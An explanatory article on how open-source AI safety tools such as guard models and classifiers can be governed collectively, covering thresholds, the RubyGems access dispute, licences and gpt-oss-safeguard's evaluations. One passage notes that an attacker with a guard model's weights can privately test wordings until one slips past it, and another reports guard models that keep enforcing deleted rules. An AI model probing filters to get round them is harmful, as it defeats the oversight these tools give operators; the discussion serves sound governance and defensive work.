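# Collective governance of open-source AI safety tools: open weights, open audit logs and codes of conduct

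## Open-source safety tools and why their control is disputed

Open-source AI safety tools are programs and models that detect, test for, block or record harmful behaviour by AI systems or their users, and that anyone may download, inspect and change. A chat service might run one on every incoming message, and a laboratory might run a different one on a new model before release. The company or research group that wrote the tool usually decides what should be treated as harmful. Collective governance is the attempt to spread that decision across more people, with published rules on who may change the tool and on how everyone else can check the changes, object to them, or leave.

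The tools fall into roughly four overlapping kinds. Guard models read a message, or the answer an AI system is about to give, and label it as allowed or not under some policy. Meta's Llama Guard is one. Another is gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels content under whatever written policy the developer supplies, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*. Evaluation and auditing programs give a model test questions or tasks and score its responses. Examples include ModelBench, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Petri, an auditing program that originated at Anthropic. Red-teaming suites attack a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo both automate such attacks. Moderation systems handle the surrounding work of comparing uploads with lists of known illegal images, queuing doubtful items for human reviewers and filing reports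 with the authorities. ROOST, an organisation launched by Columbia University and Mozilla, builds open versions of these systems.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) catalogues dozens of these tools. The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the catalogue, ModelBench uses Meta's Llama Guard classifiers for scoring. Whoever retrains the guard model can therefore shift the safety scores of models unrelated to Meta once the benchmark adopts the new version. Developers also use guard models to clean training data and search old logs for problems, so one team's idea of harm can affect work far outside that team.

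### What there is to control

A guard model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The weights are learned from training data, which consists of example messages that people or other models have labeled as harmless, harmful, or harmful in a particular way. The labels follow a written policy that defines each category. In some tools, the model learns the policy through these labels, so changing the policy means training the model again. In others, the developer supplies the policy along with each message and can rewrite it in an afternoon.

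The files are kept in a repository, an online folder that also stores the history of every change. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes into it. The host is the organisation that holds the project's accounts, name and money, and it may also employ the maintainers. A licence sets the legal terms on which everyone else may use the files. If the licence allows it, a dissatisfied user can copy the files and develop them separately as a fork.

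"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, although people in the field often use them interchangeably. A model has open weights when anyone may download them. Outsiders can then run, probe and retrain the model, but the weights don't show how it was made. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, also requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Few safety filters came close to that in the comparison by François and colleagues. Of the twenty filters they listed, counting different sizes of the same model separately, sixteen had open weights. Four of those also had public training data, and only two of the four, WildGuard and MD-Judge, carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models came as weights alone, on Meta's and Google's own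 terms.

The difference between open weights and open training data matters when someone disputes a tool's output. Suppose a guard model keeps flagging ordinary medical questions as talk of self-harm. A user with the weights can demonstrate the problem and try to train it away, but outsiders need the data to tell whether careless labelling, a badly worded policy or a shortage of medical examples caused it.

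### What a threshold decides

Many classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the service blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones, so the choice is not purely technical.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its filter wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless messages. At 2%, it wrongly flags 19,800. In this example, the higher false-alarm rate comes with an increase in the share of harmful messages caught, from 90% to 95%.

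| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Harmful messages caught | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 48% | 32% |

The change catches 500 more harmful messages but wrongly blocks 9,900 more harmless ones, about twenty for each extra catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful message compared with blocking a harmless one. Most people would accept the change if the harmful messages were from adults grooming children. They might well reject it in a support forum for survivors of violence, where a classifier is likely to flag much of the conversation. A better model would block fewer harmless messages for each extra harmful one it caught, but someone would still have to choose the threshold for every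 user of the service. A maintainer who ships a default threshold makes that choice for every service that doesn't change it.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. If a benchmark used this filter as its judge and a model gave 100,000 harmless answers, the benchmark would report 1,000 of them as unsafe at the higher threshold and 2,000 at the lower one. The same model would look twice as dangerous at the lower threshold.

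An overall false-alarm rate can hide that a filter makes more mistakes on some topics than on others. If 49,500 of the harmless messages, one in twenty, mention a religion or a sexual orientation, and the filter wrongly flags a tenth of those, that makes 4,950 false alarms. If the other 940,500 harmless messages produce another 4,950, the overall rate is still 1%, but half of the false alarms fall on a twentieth of the harmless messages. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, had a similar problem. François and colleagues recount that early versions rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words appeared so often in the abusive comments in the training data. The service also seems to have flagged German more heavily than other languages, and developers had to run their own tests to find such problems.

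Those developers are now losing the tool. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026, and its operators offer no direct help with migration. Because the service is hosted, its users have no copy of the model to run themselves.

### The advocates' case

Advocates of collective control object that experts usually identify the risks and engineers build the safeguards, while users only receive the result. *Preserving Agency* (2025), a post from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, calls this paternalistic. It gives the example of a companion chatbot that answers every mention of feelings by sending the user to a professional. That may be right for someone in crisis, but it dismisses someone who has had a tiresome day at work, with no explanation and nobody to complain to. The post proposes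 letting the people concerned help set the limits, such as teachers, students and administrators for a classroom system, or patients, carers and doctors for a medical one.

François and colleagues give four reasons for involving outsiders. First, knowledge of how systems fail is scattered, and people who live with a failure often know about it before the developers do. Second, institutions have incentives that conflict with safety, which outside review can offset. Third, people affected by a system have a democratic claim to a say in it. Fourth, wider participation keeps knowledge and influence from concentrating in a few large companies. The second reason seems the hardest to dismiss, since it holds even when a company's experts are excellent. François and colleagues offer some support for the first with their survey, in which most guard models handled English only. They also concede that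 the published lists of AI harms they started from probably overrepresent developers' views.

A more modest argument for open tools is that sharing them would spare small developers the work of building their own. According to ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, these developers often can't build safety tools from scratch, find that ready-made ones fit badly, and sometimes can't get access to them at all. This argument doesn't establish a need for collective control, because it would hold just as well if one benevolent company ran the open tools.

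Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) takes up that gap directly. The occasion was the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, which the post welcomes with a reservation: OpenAI had opened the tool and kept to itself the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. Openness had reached the technology and stopped short of the norms. The post then lists what shared governance would need:

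- open safety benchmarks that researchers and communities develop together
- shared classifications of risk and well-being, in place of each company's private policy
- evaluations that cover social and relational harms
- governance by several groups of stakeholders, beyond the company in charge
- public registries of safeguards that communities have built
- testing that ordinary participants can join, alongside the expert red-teamers

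Five of these six are things to build, while the fourth concerns who makes decisions. It leaves open how anyone would get a seat, what a majority could order, and how to remove a person who misused the position.

Metagov is a community of researchers and practitioners who study self-governance online. Its *Collective Governance for AI* defines collective governance as a practice that "makes structures of power accountable to those affected by them", such as electing board members, proposing a policy, submitting a code improvement or organising a union. Its main idea is to treat AI as a set of layers (data, training, tuning, interfaces and so on), some of which are small enough for a community to run, rather than as a single system that only very large companies can manage. Safety tools fit this argument fairly well. For example, Prompt Guard, a Meta model that detects attempts to trick an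 AI system, has 86 million parameters and can run on a laptop.

The usual objection is that publishing a safeguard shows attackers how to get round it. Hugging Face replies that in computer security, systems that depend on secrecy tend to break, while those that survive public attack tend to last. The analogy is imperfect, because an encryption method can be public only if its users keep the key secret, and a guard model has no key. An attacker with the weights can privately try thousands of wordings until one gets through, and no one sees the failures. Defenders get the same access. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported a general view among security specialists that open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers, but admitted that it could not foresee every use of AI. That presumption is reasonable, but neither Hugging Face post tests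 it on guard models.

Full openness is hardly possible for tools that detect images of child sexual abuse. Many countries forbid possessing such images, so a community can't share the training data or check the labels. Code for matching images can be open, but access to databases of known material requires permission from their holders. Some central authority therefore has to remain. *Preserving Agency* accepts the general point, and its author wrote in a summary on Hugging Face that top-down measures would still be necessary in some cases.

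François and colleagues worry that participation can become unpaid labour for the benefit of companies, and they cite research on blood donation suggesting that offering money may put volunteers off. Neither their proceedings nor the two Hugging Face posts compare a collectively governed tool with a company-run one to measure which made fewer mistakes or corrected them sooner. Their case for collective governance rests instead on principle, on analogy with other software, and on failures of the existing arrangement, such as Perspective's.

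Hugging Face's future has meanwhile become part of the dispute. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. More than 18 million people share over 3 million models there. By late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The sale had not closed by December 4, and Nvidia was still aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Although Nvidia may keep its promises,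 a community that stores its guard model on the site would want to know what it could do if Nvidia broke them.

### Three instruments

Communities that want more than promises mostly use open weights, public logs and codes of conduct, each of which gives outsiders a different power.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's open weights can keep running it, set a different threshold or retrain it, whatever the original maker does next. A maker who knows this has some reason to listen to them. The main doubt is that a fork starts without the original's training data, funding, name or users, so in practice only those with enough money to start again may be able to break away from the maker.

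An open audit log lets others see who did what and when. For example, it might show that a named maintainer lowered the alarm threshold on a certain day and which colleague approved the change. A user who notices that false alarms have doubled can then trace the cause to a decision and a person. The main doubt is that a log contains only what its keepers record, and it has no effect unless someone with the authority to act reads it.

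Codes of conduct set rules for how participants must behave, a procedure for complaints, and penalties up to exclusion. They let others sanction a maintainer who, for example, bullies critics out of a project. The main doubt is that the people who enforce the code often owe their positions to the company that hosts the project and pays for its servers, which makes it far harder to discipline that company than a rude volunteer.

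## Listing who can change the tool

The first step in setting up shared governance is to list every control point, meaning every account, key, right or asset whose holder can change, block or ship the tool. If one maintainer can upload a new model alone, that person can bypass a charter that requires nine maintainers to vote on every release. The list should name each holder and state what that person can do alone and how the group would recover access if the person disappeared.

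For a guard model it would look roughly like this. (A signing key is a secret number with which a project marks its files as genuine.)

| Control point | What a holder can do alone | Holders who are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Accept changes, remove maintainers, delete the project | Owners of the account one level above the repository |
| Package publishing rights | Send out a version that users' systems install automatically | Anyone who can edit the automatic release script |
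| Signing keys | Make a file pass as an official release | Anyone with a backup copy |
| Account hosting the weights | Swap or withdraw the model | Staff of the hosting site |
| Name and domain | Decide which download counts as official | Whoever applied for the trademark or pays for the domain |
| Training data | Relabel examples and retrain | A company with the only full copy |
| Policy text | Redefine what counts as harmful | Whoever edits the default settings |
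| Servers | Change what hosted users get, read their messages | Former staff who copied a shared password |
| Money | Stop paying for servers and staff | Anyone else who can sign for the bank account |

The shared password vault and the mailbox that receives password resets also belong on the list, because they give access to many of the other items. Anyone who can read that mailbox can often take over an account by resetting its password, which locks out the person who knew the old one.

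The programmers who maintained Ruby's packaging tools had no such list in September 2025, and neither did the organisation that paid many of them.

### Who held RubyGems

Ruby is a programming language whose users share code in packages called gems. The website RubyGems.org stores the gems, RubyGems installs them, and Bundler picks versions that work together. Volunteers did most of the work on all three. Ruby Central, a non-profit founded in 2001 to run conferences, paid for the hosting. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a smaller non-profit that had paid some of the maintainers, according to *A brief history of RubyGems.org* (Brockmeier, 2025).

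The two sides later disagreed about whether the merger had given Ruby Central control of the open-source projects. Brockmeier (2025) reports in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that the merger agreement gave it no such control. Ruby Central pointed to the projects' introductory files, which had named it as their manager since the merger.

Actual control depended on GitHub, the site that stored the code. A GitHub repository usually belongs to an organisation, which can in turn belong to an enterprise account. Five people had admin rights over the RubyGems enterprise account: André Arko, Samuel Giddins, Martin Emde, Hiroshi Shibata and Colby Swandale. According to *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not have these rights, so he could not remove anyone without asking one of the five. (Schneems is Richard Schneeman, who joined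 Ruby Central's open-source committee after the dispute began.) Permission to deploy the website also depended on membership of GitHub teams in the same organisation.

### The removals of September 9 and 18

Ruby Central was short of money that summer. Its budget for RubyGems.org had grown from $1.2 million in 2024 to $1.4 million in 2025, and Haught told a conference in June that the organization had not raised the full amount. About 62% of the funding came from grants, which were running out. Sidekiq, a software company, had withdrawn $250,000 because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails and a divisive figure, to speak at its conference. Shopify, the e-commerce company, had committed $1 million over four years.

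One saving came from a backup on-call shift, for which Arko's consultancy received about $50,000 a year. Arko offered to cover the shift without pay in exchange for the website's access logs, which include users' IP addresses. He says he wanted only company-level information. Ruby Central's leadership thought the deal crossed ethical and legal lines. On August 25, Arko announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. He was building it with Giddins, who was leaving his job at Ruby Central. The next day, Haught wrote to the open-source committee that he "was already planning on accelerating removing André".

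On the evening of September 9, US time, Shibata, acting on a request from Haught, removed enterprise admin rights from Arko, Giddins and Emde, cut their role in the organisation to read-only, and invited Haught in as an admin. Emde wasn't leaving, but Shibata removed his rights because he did not know why Arko had granted them in 2023. Ellen Dash, another maintainer, wrote in an early account that everyone except Haught and Shibata had lost their rights, but the audit logs that schneems used show changes to these three.

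Emde responded on September 14 with a draft governance policy modelled on Homebrew's, another package manager. The draft defined an owner as anyone with owner permissions on GitHub and required a vote to remove an owner for any reason except inactivity. A day later Shibata restored the three men's rights, while Haught kept his. Emde told Brockmeier that any of the restored maintainers could then have removed Haught and Shibata, and that they had been asked "not to seek revenge".

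The truce lasted three days. At a meeting on September 17, four maintainers told Haught that they rejected giving a Ruby Central employee any access to the GitHub organisation. The next day Ruby Central's board voted to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the live service and their right to change the code. Haught carried out the decision and also removed Emde and David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor, from the enterprise account. He had meant to lower their rank, but he removed all four from every team and repository. The only way to undo this on GitHub is to send each person a new invitation, which they must accept. He apologised by email the same day and commented on Emde's draft that he was "committed to find the right governance model". By October 20 he had not returned to the discussion.

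Ruby Central also took away their rights to publish the Bundler and RubyGems packages. Dash lost her access over the following hours and published the first account of the affair. Josef Šimánek, the last of the six people who call themselves the former maintainers, removed himself in protest on September 23.

### The access nobody revoked

The website ran on rented servers at Amazon Web Services. Two staff members and Arko had access to the password for the root account, which overrides all other accounts. On September 18 Ruby Central withdrew Arko's personal credentials but left the root password unchanged, according to its *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*. About ten hours after Ruby Central notified him, someone logged in as root, changed the password and reduced other users' privileges.

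Arko (2025) says that was him. In *The RubyGems "security incident"*, he explains that he was on call, had received contradictory messages, and feared that an attacker had taken over somebody's account. The explanation is partly plausible. Haught had already emailed him that his production access and on-call work were over, but a second email from Haught had described the GitHub removals as a mistake.

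Ruby Central took eleven days to notice that it had lost the root password. It found out on September 30, when Arko wrote to say that he still had access and the programmer Joel Drapper published screenshots minutes later. Staff reset the password and regained the account within about an hour. Arko says he had deliberately left the account registered to a Ruby Central email address, which is presumably why the reset worked. On October 5 he reported that other shared credentials still worked. He also still owned the GitHub organisation named "rubycentral". The accounts for on-call alerts and user support were in his name, and he couldn't hand them over because Ruby Central had disabled the Google account he needed to do it.

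Ruby Central found no evidence that anyone had copied user data. In March 2026, its board admitted that an outside audit could not determine whether anyone had, because key logs no longer existed by the time of the review.

### The move to the Ruby core team

On October 17, 2025, Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over RubyGems and Bundler from Ruby Central (quoted in LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership*). Ruby Central kept the website and expected to keep sharing management of both tools, according to its executive director, Cureton, in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler*. None of the locked-out maintainers had been told in advance. They had already started a breakaway service, gem.coop.

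Nine days later the six offered to give Matsumoto everything they still claimed, once they had reached a legal settlement with Ruby Central. The offer covered the enterprise account, two GitHub organisations, 70 repositories, the Bundler name and logo, and trademark applications in the US, the EU and Japan (André, David and colleagues, 2025, *We want to move Ruby forward*). Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, who had tried to mediate, called the move to the core team "the best outcome that was actually attainable" (Gooding, 2025, *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler*).

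There was still no settlement by the following summer. On July 30, Arko (2026) wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that he still claimed the name Bundler and that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him. Releases continued during the dispute, which had started with Shibata's changes on September 9, 2025. On November 16, 2026, Shibata (2026) introduced version 4.1 of both tools in *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1*.

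### Why Ruby Central did it

The former maintainers attribute what happened to pressure from a sponsor. In *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*, Drapper reports that Shopify threatened to withdraw its money unless Ruby Central took full control of the repositories and packages, and demanded that Arko stay out. Drapper, a former Shopify employee, had spoken to about a dozen people and watched a recording of the September 17 meeting. The recording is good evidence for his claim that Haught understood the difference between the open-source code and the website that Ruby Central ran, but his claims about Shopify rest on sources he doesn't name. Arko and Rodríguez both say someone told them that sponsorship depended on removals. Jean Boussier, who had left Shopify after friction with its chief executive, asked two former colleagues, who told him the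 company had never made such a threat.

The best support for the maintainers came from inside Ruby Central. Its treasurer, Freedom Dumlao, wrote in *A board member's perspective of the RubyGems controversy*, published as apiguy, that the board had a deadline to put controls in place or "lose the funding that we use to keep those things online". Less than 24 hours remained, and he felt that a vote against would have begun the closure of Ruby Central. He did not name a sponsor in the post.

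A month later Ruby Central denied that any sponsor had set a deadline. Its *Source of Truth Update* (2025) said that the board had worked to an internal timeline and that sponsorship agreements gave companies no say over staff or operations. This is hard to reconcile with what the treasurer had written, and it rests mostly on Ruby Central's word, because the board has never published its minutes. Ruby Central's first public explanation, *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025), had instead emphasised supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software on its way to users. Yet the October update reported no measurable rise in attacks on RubyGems.org.

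In the incident report of March 2026, Schneems treats the affair as a botched offboarding. Two people with extensive access were leaving, Ruby Central had no checklist for removing them, and its director didn't have the permissions to do it. Schneems spent more than 20 hours on interviews and chasing leads, and several times that on chats and access logs. His strongest evidence is Haught's message of August 26, because Haught evidently wanted Arko out before the sponsors made their offer. One of Drapper's sources placed that offer at the Rails World conference of September 4 and 5.

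But the message does not rule out sponsor pressure. Drapper's sources also suggested that Shopify had been pressing for Arko's removal for some time, and the incident report does not mention the deadline that Dumlao described. The logs record who removed whom, to the second, but not why the board felt it had to vote on September 18. Offboarding explains fairly well why Ruby Central chose Arko and Giddins, but fear of losing money seems a better explanation of the hurry, whether or not a sponsor made an explicit threat.

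### Rules on paper and rights in practice

Outsiders could not check most of this as it happened. Brockmeier points out that GitHub shows people's roles only to organisation members who can change a repository's code. Even Haught could not read the enterprise account's audit log until he became an admin. The public had only conflicting accounts for six months, until Schneeman published the log entries.

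Bundler's written policies were public and allowed a person who had contributed regularly for six months to become a maintainer unless an existing one objected. They did not settle who should own the GitHub accounts or how the others could remove an owner. Bundler's *Team changes* had a five-step checklist for removing a departing member from the package's list of owners, the team page, a list in the code, the GitHub team and the chat channel. It omitted the enterprise account, the servers, the password vault and the alert service. Yet someone publishing a full release also needed server credentials that Ruby Central managed, according to Bundler's release instructions.

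Under RubyGems' one rule about removing access, committers could lose their rights after twelve months without activity. Apparently nobody had applied it for years. When Ruby Central trimmed the GitHub teams on September 18, fourteen of the fifteen people affected had contributed nothing since 2022 or earlier, and two of those fourteen had never contributed any code.

The dispute was partly about which control point mattered. Arko argued that Ruby Central could have copied the code and secured the copy. Ruby Central replied that a copy would not have been the official tool while individuals could still publish packages under the official name. Ruby Central seems right about the packages, but its argument is weaker for its own website, where it could already choose what code to run. It also had power over package ownership, because administrators of RubyGems.org can change the listed owners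 of any package. Ruby Central said in *Our Stewardship* that it had not reassigned ownership unilaterally. A project that lists its package publishers should also list the operators of the package site and of the site that hosts its weights.

Schneeman later drafted new rules for RubyGems under the core team. They separate the power to decide on a change from the ability to make it. The access team can change anyone's permissions but should do so only when another team asks, and it must tell its members who changed what and why. There should also be a public log of these changes, where security allows. Jeremy Evans, a reviewer, objected to a clause that let Ruby Central choose some members of the access team, because "funding should not imply control". Schneeman agreed in principle and replied that the draft gave Ruby Central no power to appoint people to the other teams.

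The separation is sensible, but it isn't enforced if one account can still do everything. After the dispute, the *Petition for Multi-Approval Organization Ownership Controls on GitHub* asked the company to let projects require several owners' approval before anyone adds or removes an owner. Emde's draft policy would have lacked that protection even if the maintainers had adopted it in time. In the new home, a Ruby committer found that the committers' team had unexpectedly lost write access to more than a dozen repositories, according to Ruby's *Permissions for committers for ex-default/bundled/unbundled gems repositories*.

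### Counting the people who matter

Suppose a guard-model project has nine maintainers who vote on each release. Three of them own the repository, two others can publish the software package, and a tenth person, perhaps the researcher who first trained the model, controls the account that hosts the weights. Users' systems download the newest weights automatically.

One person can release a changed model even after a vote against it. If the maintainers vote nine to nothing against a new version that flags far more messages, the holder of the weights account can still upload it, and it will reach users that night. Either package publisher could do much the same by pointing the software at a different file.

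The smallest number of people whose departure would stop releases is also one. If the holder of the weights account leaves, falls ill or loses the password, nobody can publish new weights, however many maintainers remain.

Both numbers follow from one rule. If a control point has *h* holders and *k* of them must approve each action, then any *k* of them can misuse it together, and it stops working once *h* − *k* + 1 have left. The project's value for each number is the lowest among its control points. The table applies the rule to the weights account and the publishing rights, assuming that repository owners can reach users only through a publisher.

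| Arrangement | People needed to ship against a vote | Departures that stop releases |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one holder for weights, two for packages | 1 | 1 |
| A second holder for the weights | 1 | 2 |
| Two holders for each, and both must approve | 2 | 1 |
| Three holders for each, and any two must approve | 2 | 2 |

A second holder lets the project keep publishing releases if the first falls ill or resigns, but does not enforce the vote and gives an attacker one more person to trick. The two-person rule stops a maintainer from publishing a release alone, but if there are only two holders, either can block every release by leaving or refusing. The project needs at least three holders to keep the two-person rule and still publish releases when one holder is unavailable or refuses.

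ruby-git's *Governance*, the rules of a small Ruby library, requires at least two active maintainers with publishing rights, at least two with admin rights, and a review of all access at least once a year. Those are good rules against departures. RubyGems, however, already had five enterprise admins, and its trouble was that any one of them could remove the other four.

If a site doesn't offer a two-person rule, a crude substitute is to give one person the password and another the device that generates the login codes. Access to the recovery mailbox then needs to be split too, or whoever reads it may be able to bypass both. If the site does offer the rule, the list should name anyone who can switch it off, because a person who can do that alone can still change the tool alone.

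Even in the last row of the table, two people can overrule nine. To make a majority vote binding, the project would have to give all nine maintainers a key and require five keys for each release. Releases could then continue until five maintainers had left. But an urgent fix would also need five people, even at three in the morning, so most projects would probably settle for two out of three keys.

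## Releasing the weights and choosing a licence

The one person who could release a changed guard model despite nine votes against it would reach only users whose systems automatically fetch the newest weights. Users who keep the old file and run it on their own machines can ignore the upload, which is the main protection that open weights give. The licence determines what these users may lawfully do with the file.

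### What the releaser gives up

A company can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it can't take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open weights. The paper is about large general-purpose models, but the point also holds for small classifiers. Perspective API's users are about to lose their classifier, whereas Llama Guard 4's users would still have their copies if Meta deleted it from Hugging Face. There are probably many copies, since the page for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* shows 76,428 downloads in a single month, although repeated downloads by the same systems tend to inflate such counts.

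The releaser also can't secretly change a copy that someone has already downloaded. A company hosting a classifier can make it stricter without telling anyone, but a downloaded file stays the same until the user replaces it. This protection is weaker when a third company runs the model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of filters that stop programmers from leaking confidential data to AI assistants, used gpt-oss-safeguard through Amazon's Bedrock service, so the researchers had to trust Amazon not to alter the model. Most people can't realistically run the larger gpt-oss-safeguard at home, because it needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip.

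By releasing the weights, the releaser loses some useful powers along with the dangerous ones. It can no longer see how people use the model, so it can't spot abuse or failures in settings nobody thought of. A hosting company can fix a fault for everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open model works only where users adopt it. If a guard model had a bias like Perspective's early one, faulty copies could stay in use for years after the maintainers had corrected it.

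Releasing the weights also lets outsiders test the model without relying on the releaser. *PolicyGuard* wrote its own data-leak policy, froze it, and ran the same 927 prompts through gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and three general-purpose models. *SafePyramid* (2026), by another group, ran both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on its own benchmark. Neither study needed OpenAI's servers. A company that only hosts its classifier can refuse access to a critic or replace the model halfway through a study.

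### What the releaser keeps

A developer who releases only a model's weights keeps the training data, and can build the next version more cheaply than anyone who has to collect the data again. The original developer therefore usually decides what the next version will be, unless someone else pays for a fork.

Whoever releases the weights also chooses the default policy. In Llama Guard 4, this policy is part of the weights, because Meta trained the model on fourteen categories of harm. Most come from a scheme by MLCommons, and one covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice. The model labels each flagged message with a category, so a patients' forum can ignore flags for specialised advice. But a forum that disagrees with Meta about what counts as hate has to retrain the model.

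Defaults also have error rates. In Meta's own tests on English, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 6,900 harmful messages and flag 108,900 harmless ones in the earlier example of a million messages. A real service would probably do better, since test sets tend to include many borderline cases. Across seven other languages, the model caught an average of only 43% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. Someone with the weights can measure these rates on their own messages and retrain the model, but they then have to do most of the work themselves.

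The releaser also keeps control over the name. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks people who modify Gemma, its family of open models, to leave "gemma" out of the new model's name. Meta's licence instead requires anyone who uses Llama Guard 4 to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. A community that disagrees with the releaser can therefore take the weights but can't freely choose a name for its version.

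### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI moved the policy out of the weights and into a text that the developer supplies with each request. Suppose a forum for video games wants to find posts about cheating, an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It would go like this:

1. The forum writes a policy with instructions, definitions, descriptions of what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and a few examples close to the line.
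2. Its software sends the policy as the system message, which carries the operator's instructions, and the post as the user message.
3. The model writes out its reasoning in a separate channel, going through the policy and comparing it with the post.
4. It then returns a label in whatever form the policy asked for, such as a 1 for a violation, the number of the broken rule, or a short justification.
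5. The forum's software decides whether to hide the post, send it to a human or do nothing.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, which is a page or less of English, although the model can handle about 10,000. Developers can include several policies at once, but the guide warns that each addition slightly reduces accuracy. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which are hard for a committee to avoid when it has just reached a compromise.

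This design helps a group that wants to govern its own tool, because members can vote on a new wording and put it into force the same day. It also gives whoever can edit the wording more day-to-day power than whoever holds the weights.

The policy doesn't fully determine the model's judgements, though. OpenAI built the model on the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. If a forum's policy forbids "threats", which posts the model classifies as threats still depends partly on its training.

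*LPG* (2026) tested how strongly such built-in views can persist. The researchers took messages that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and left the other rules in place. A model that follows the policy should then call the messages safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to enforce written policies, did so in only 36%, and often kept enforcing the deleted rules. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which may do better because it reasons. A community that adopts any guard model with a changeable policy should run the same test before debating the policy's wording.

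OpenAI warns that the written reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. The reasoning can help a developer debug a policy, but when a user appeals against a blocked post, a human needs to check the decision against the rule.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three classification tests. In the hardest, the model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them for its answer to count as correct. The other two used public collections of messages, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which was made from questions people put to an open-source chatbot. OpenAI scored these two tests by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages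 that the model flags.

| Model | Every policy right | 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI made the safeguard versions from the general models in the last two rows, and the special training clearly helped. The tool that OpenAI kept internal did even better on the hardest test.

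A model can score 46.3% and still get most of its individual decisions right, because the score only counts cases where it judges every policy correctly. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to judge each one correctly about 93% of the time to get the same score. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, so a forum with one policy can't calculate the single-policy accuracy it would care about.

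F1 has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reflect how a service weighs missed cases against false alarms. The filter in the earlier threshold example has an F1 of 62% at the higher threshold and 48% at the lower one. The higher threshold therefore scores better, even for a service that would accept more false alarms to catch adults grooming children. A group choosing a guard model needs separate rates for missed cases and false alarms, measured on its own kind of messages, and OpenAI's report gives neither rate.

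Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly. The multi-policy test used OpenAI's own policies and labels. The model also used OpenAI's internal policies for the public 2022 messages, and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat. The report also compares fourteen languages, but it does so with general-knowledge questions in a chat setting, and this is weak evidence of how well the model recognises abuse in Swahili.

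OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. To reduce this load, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

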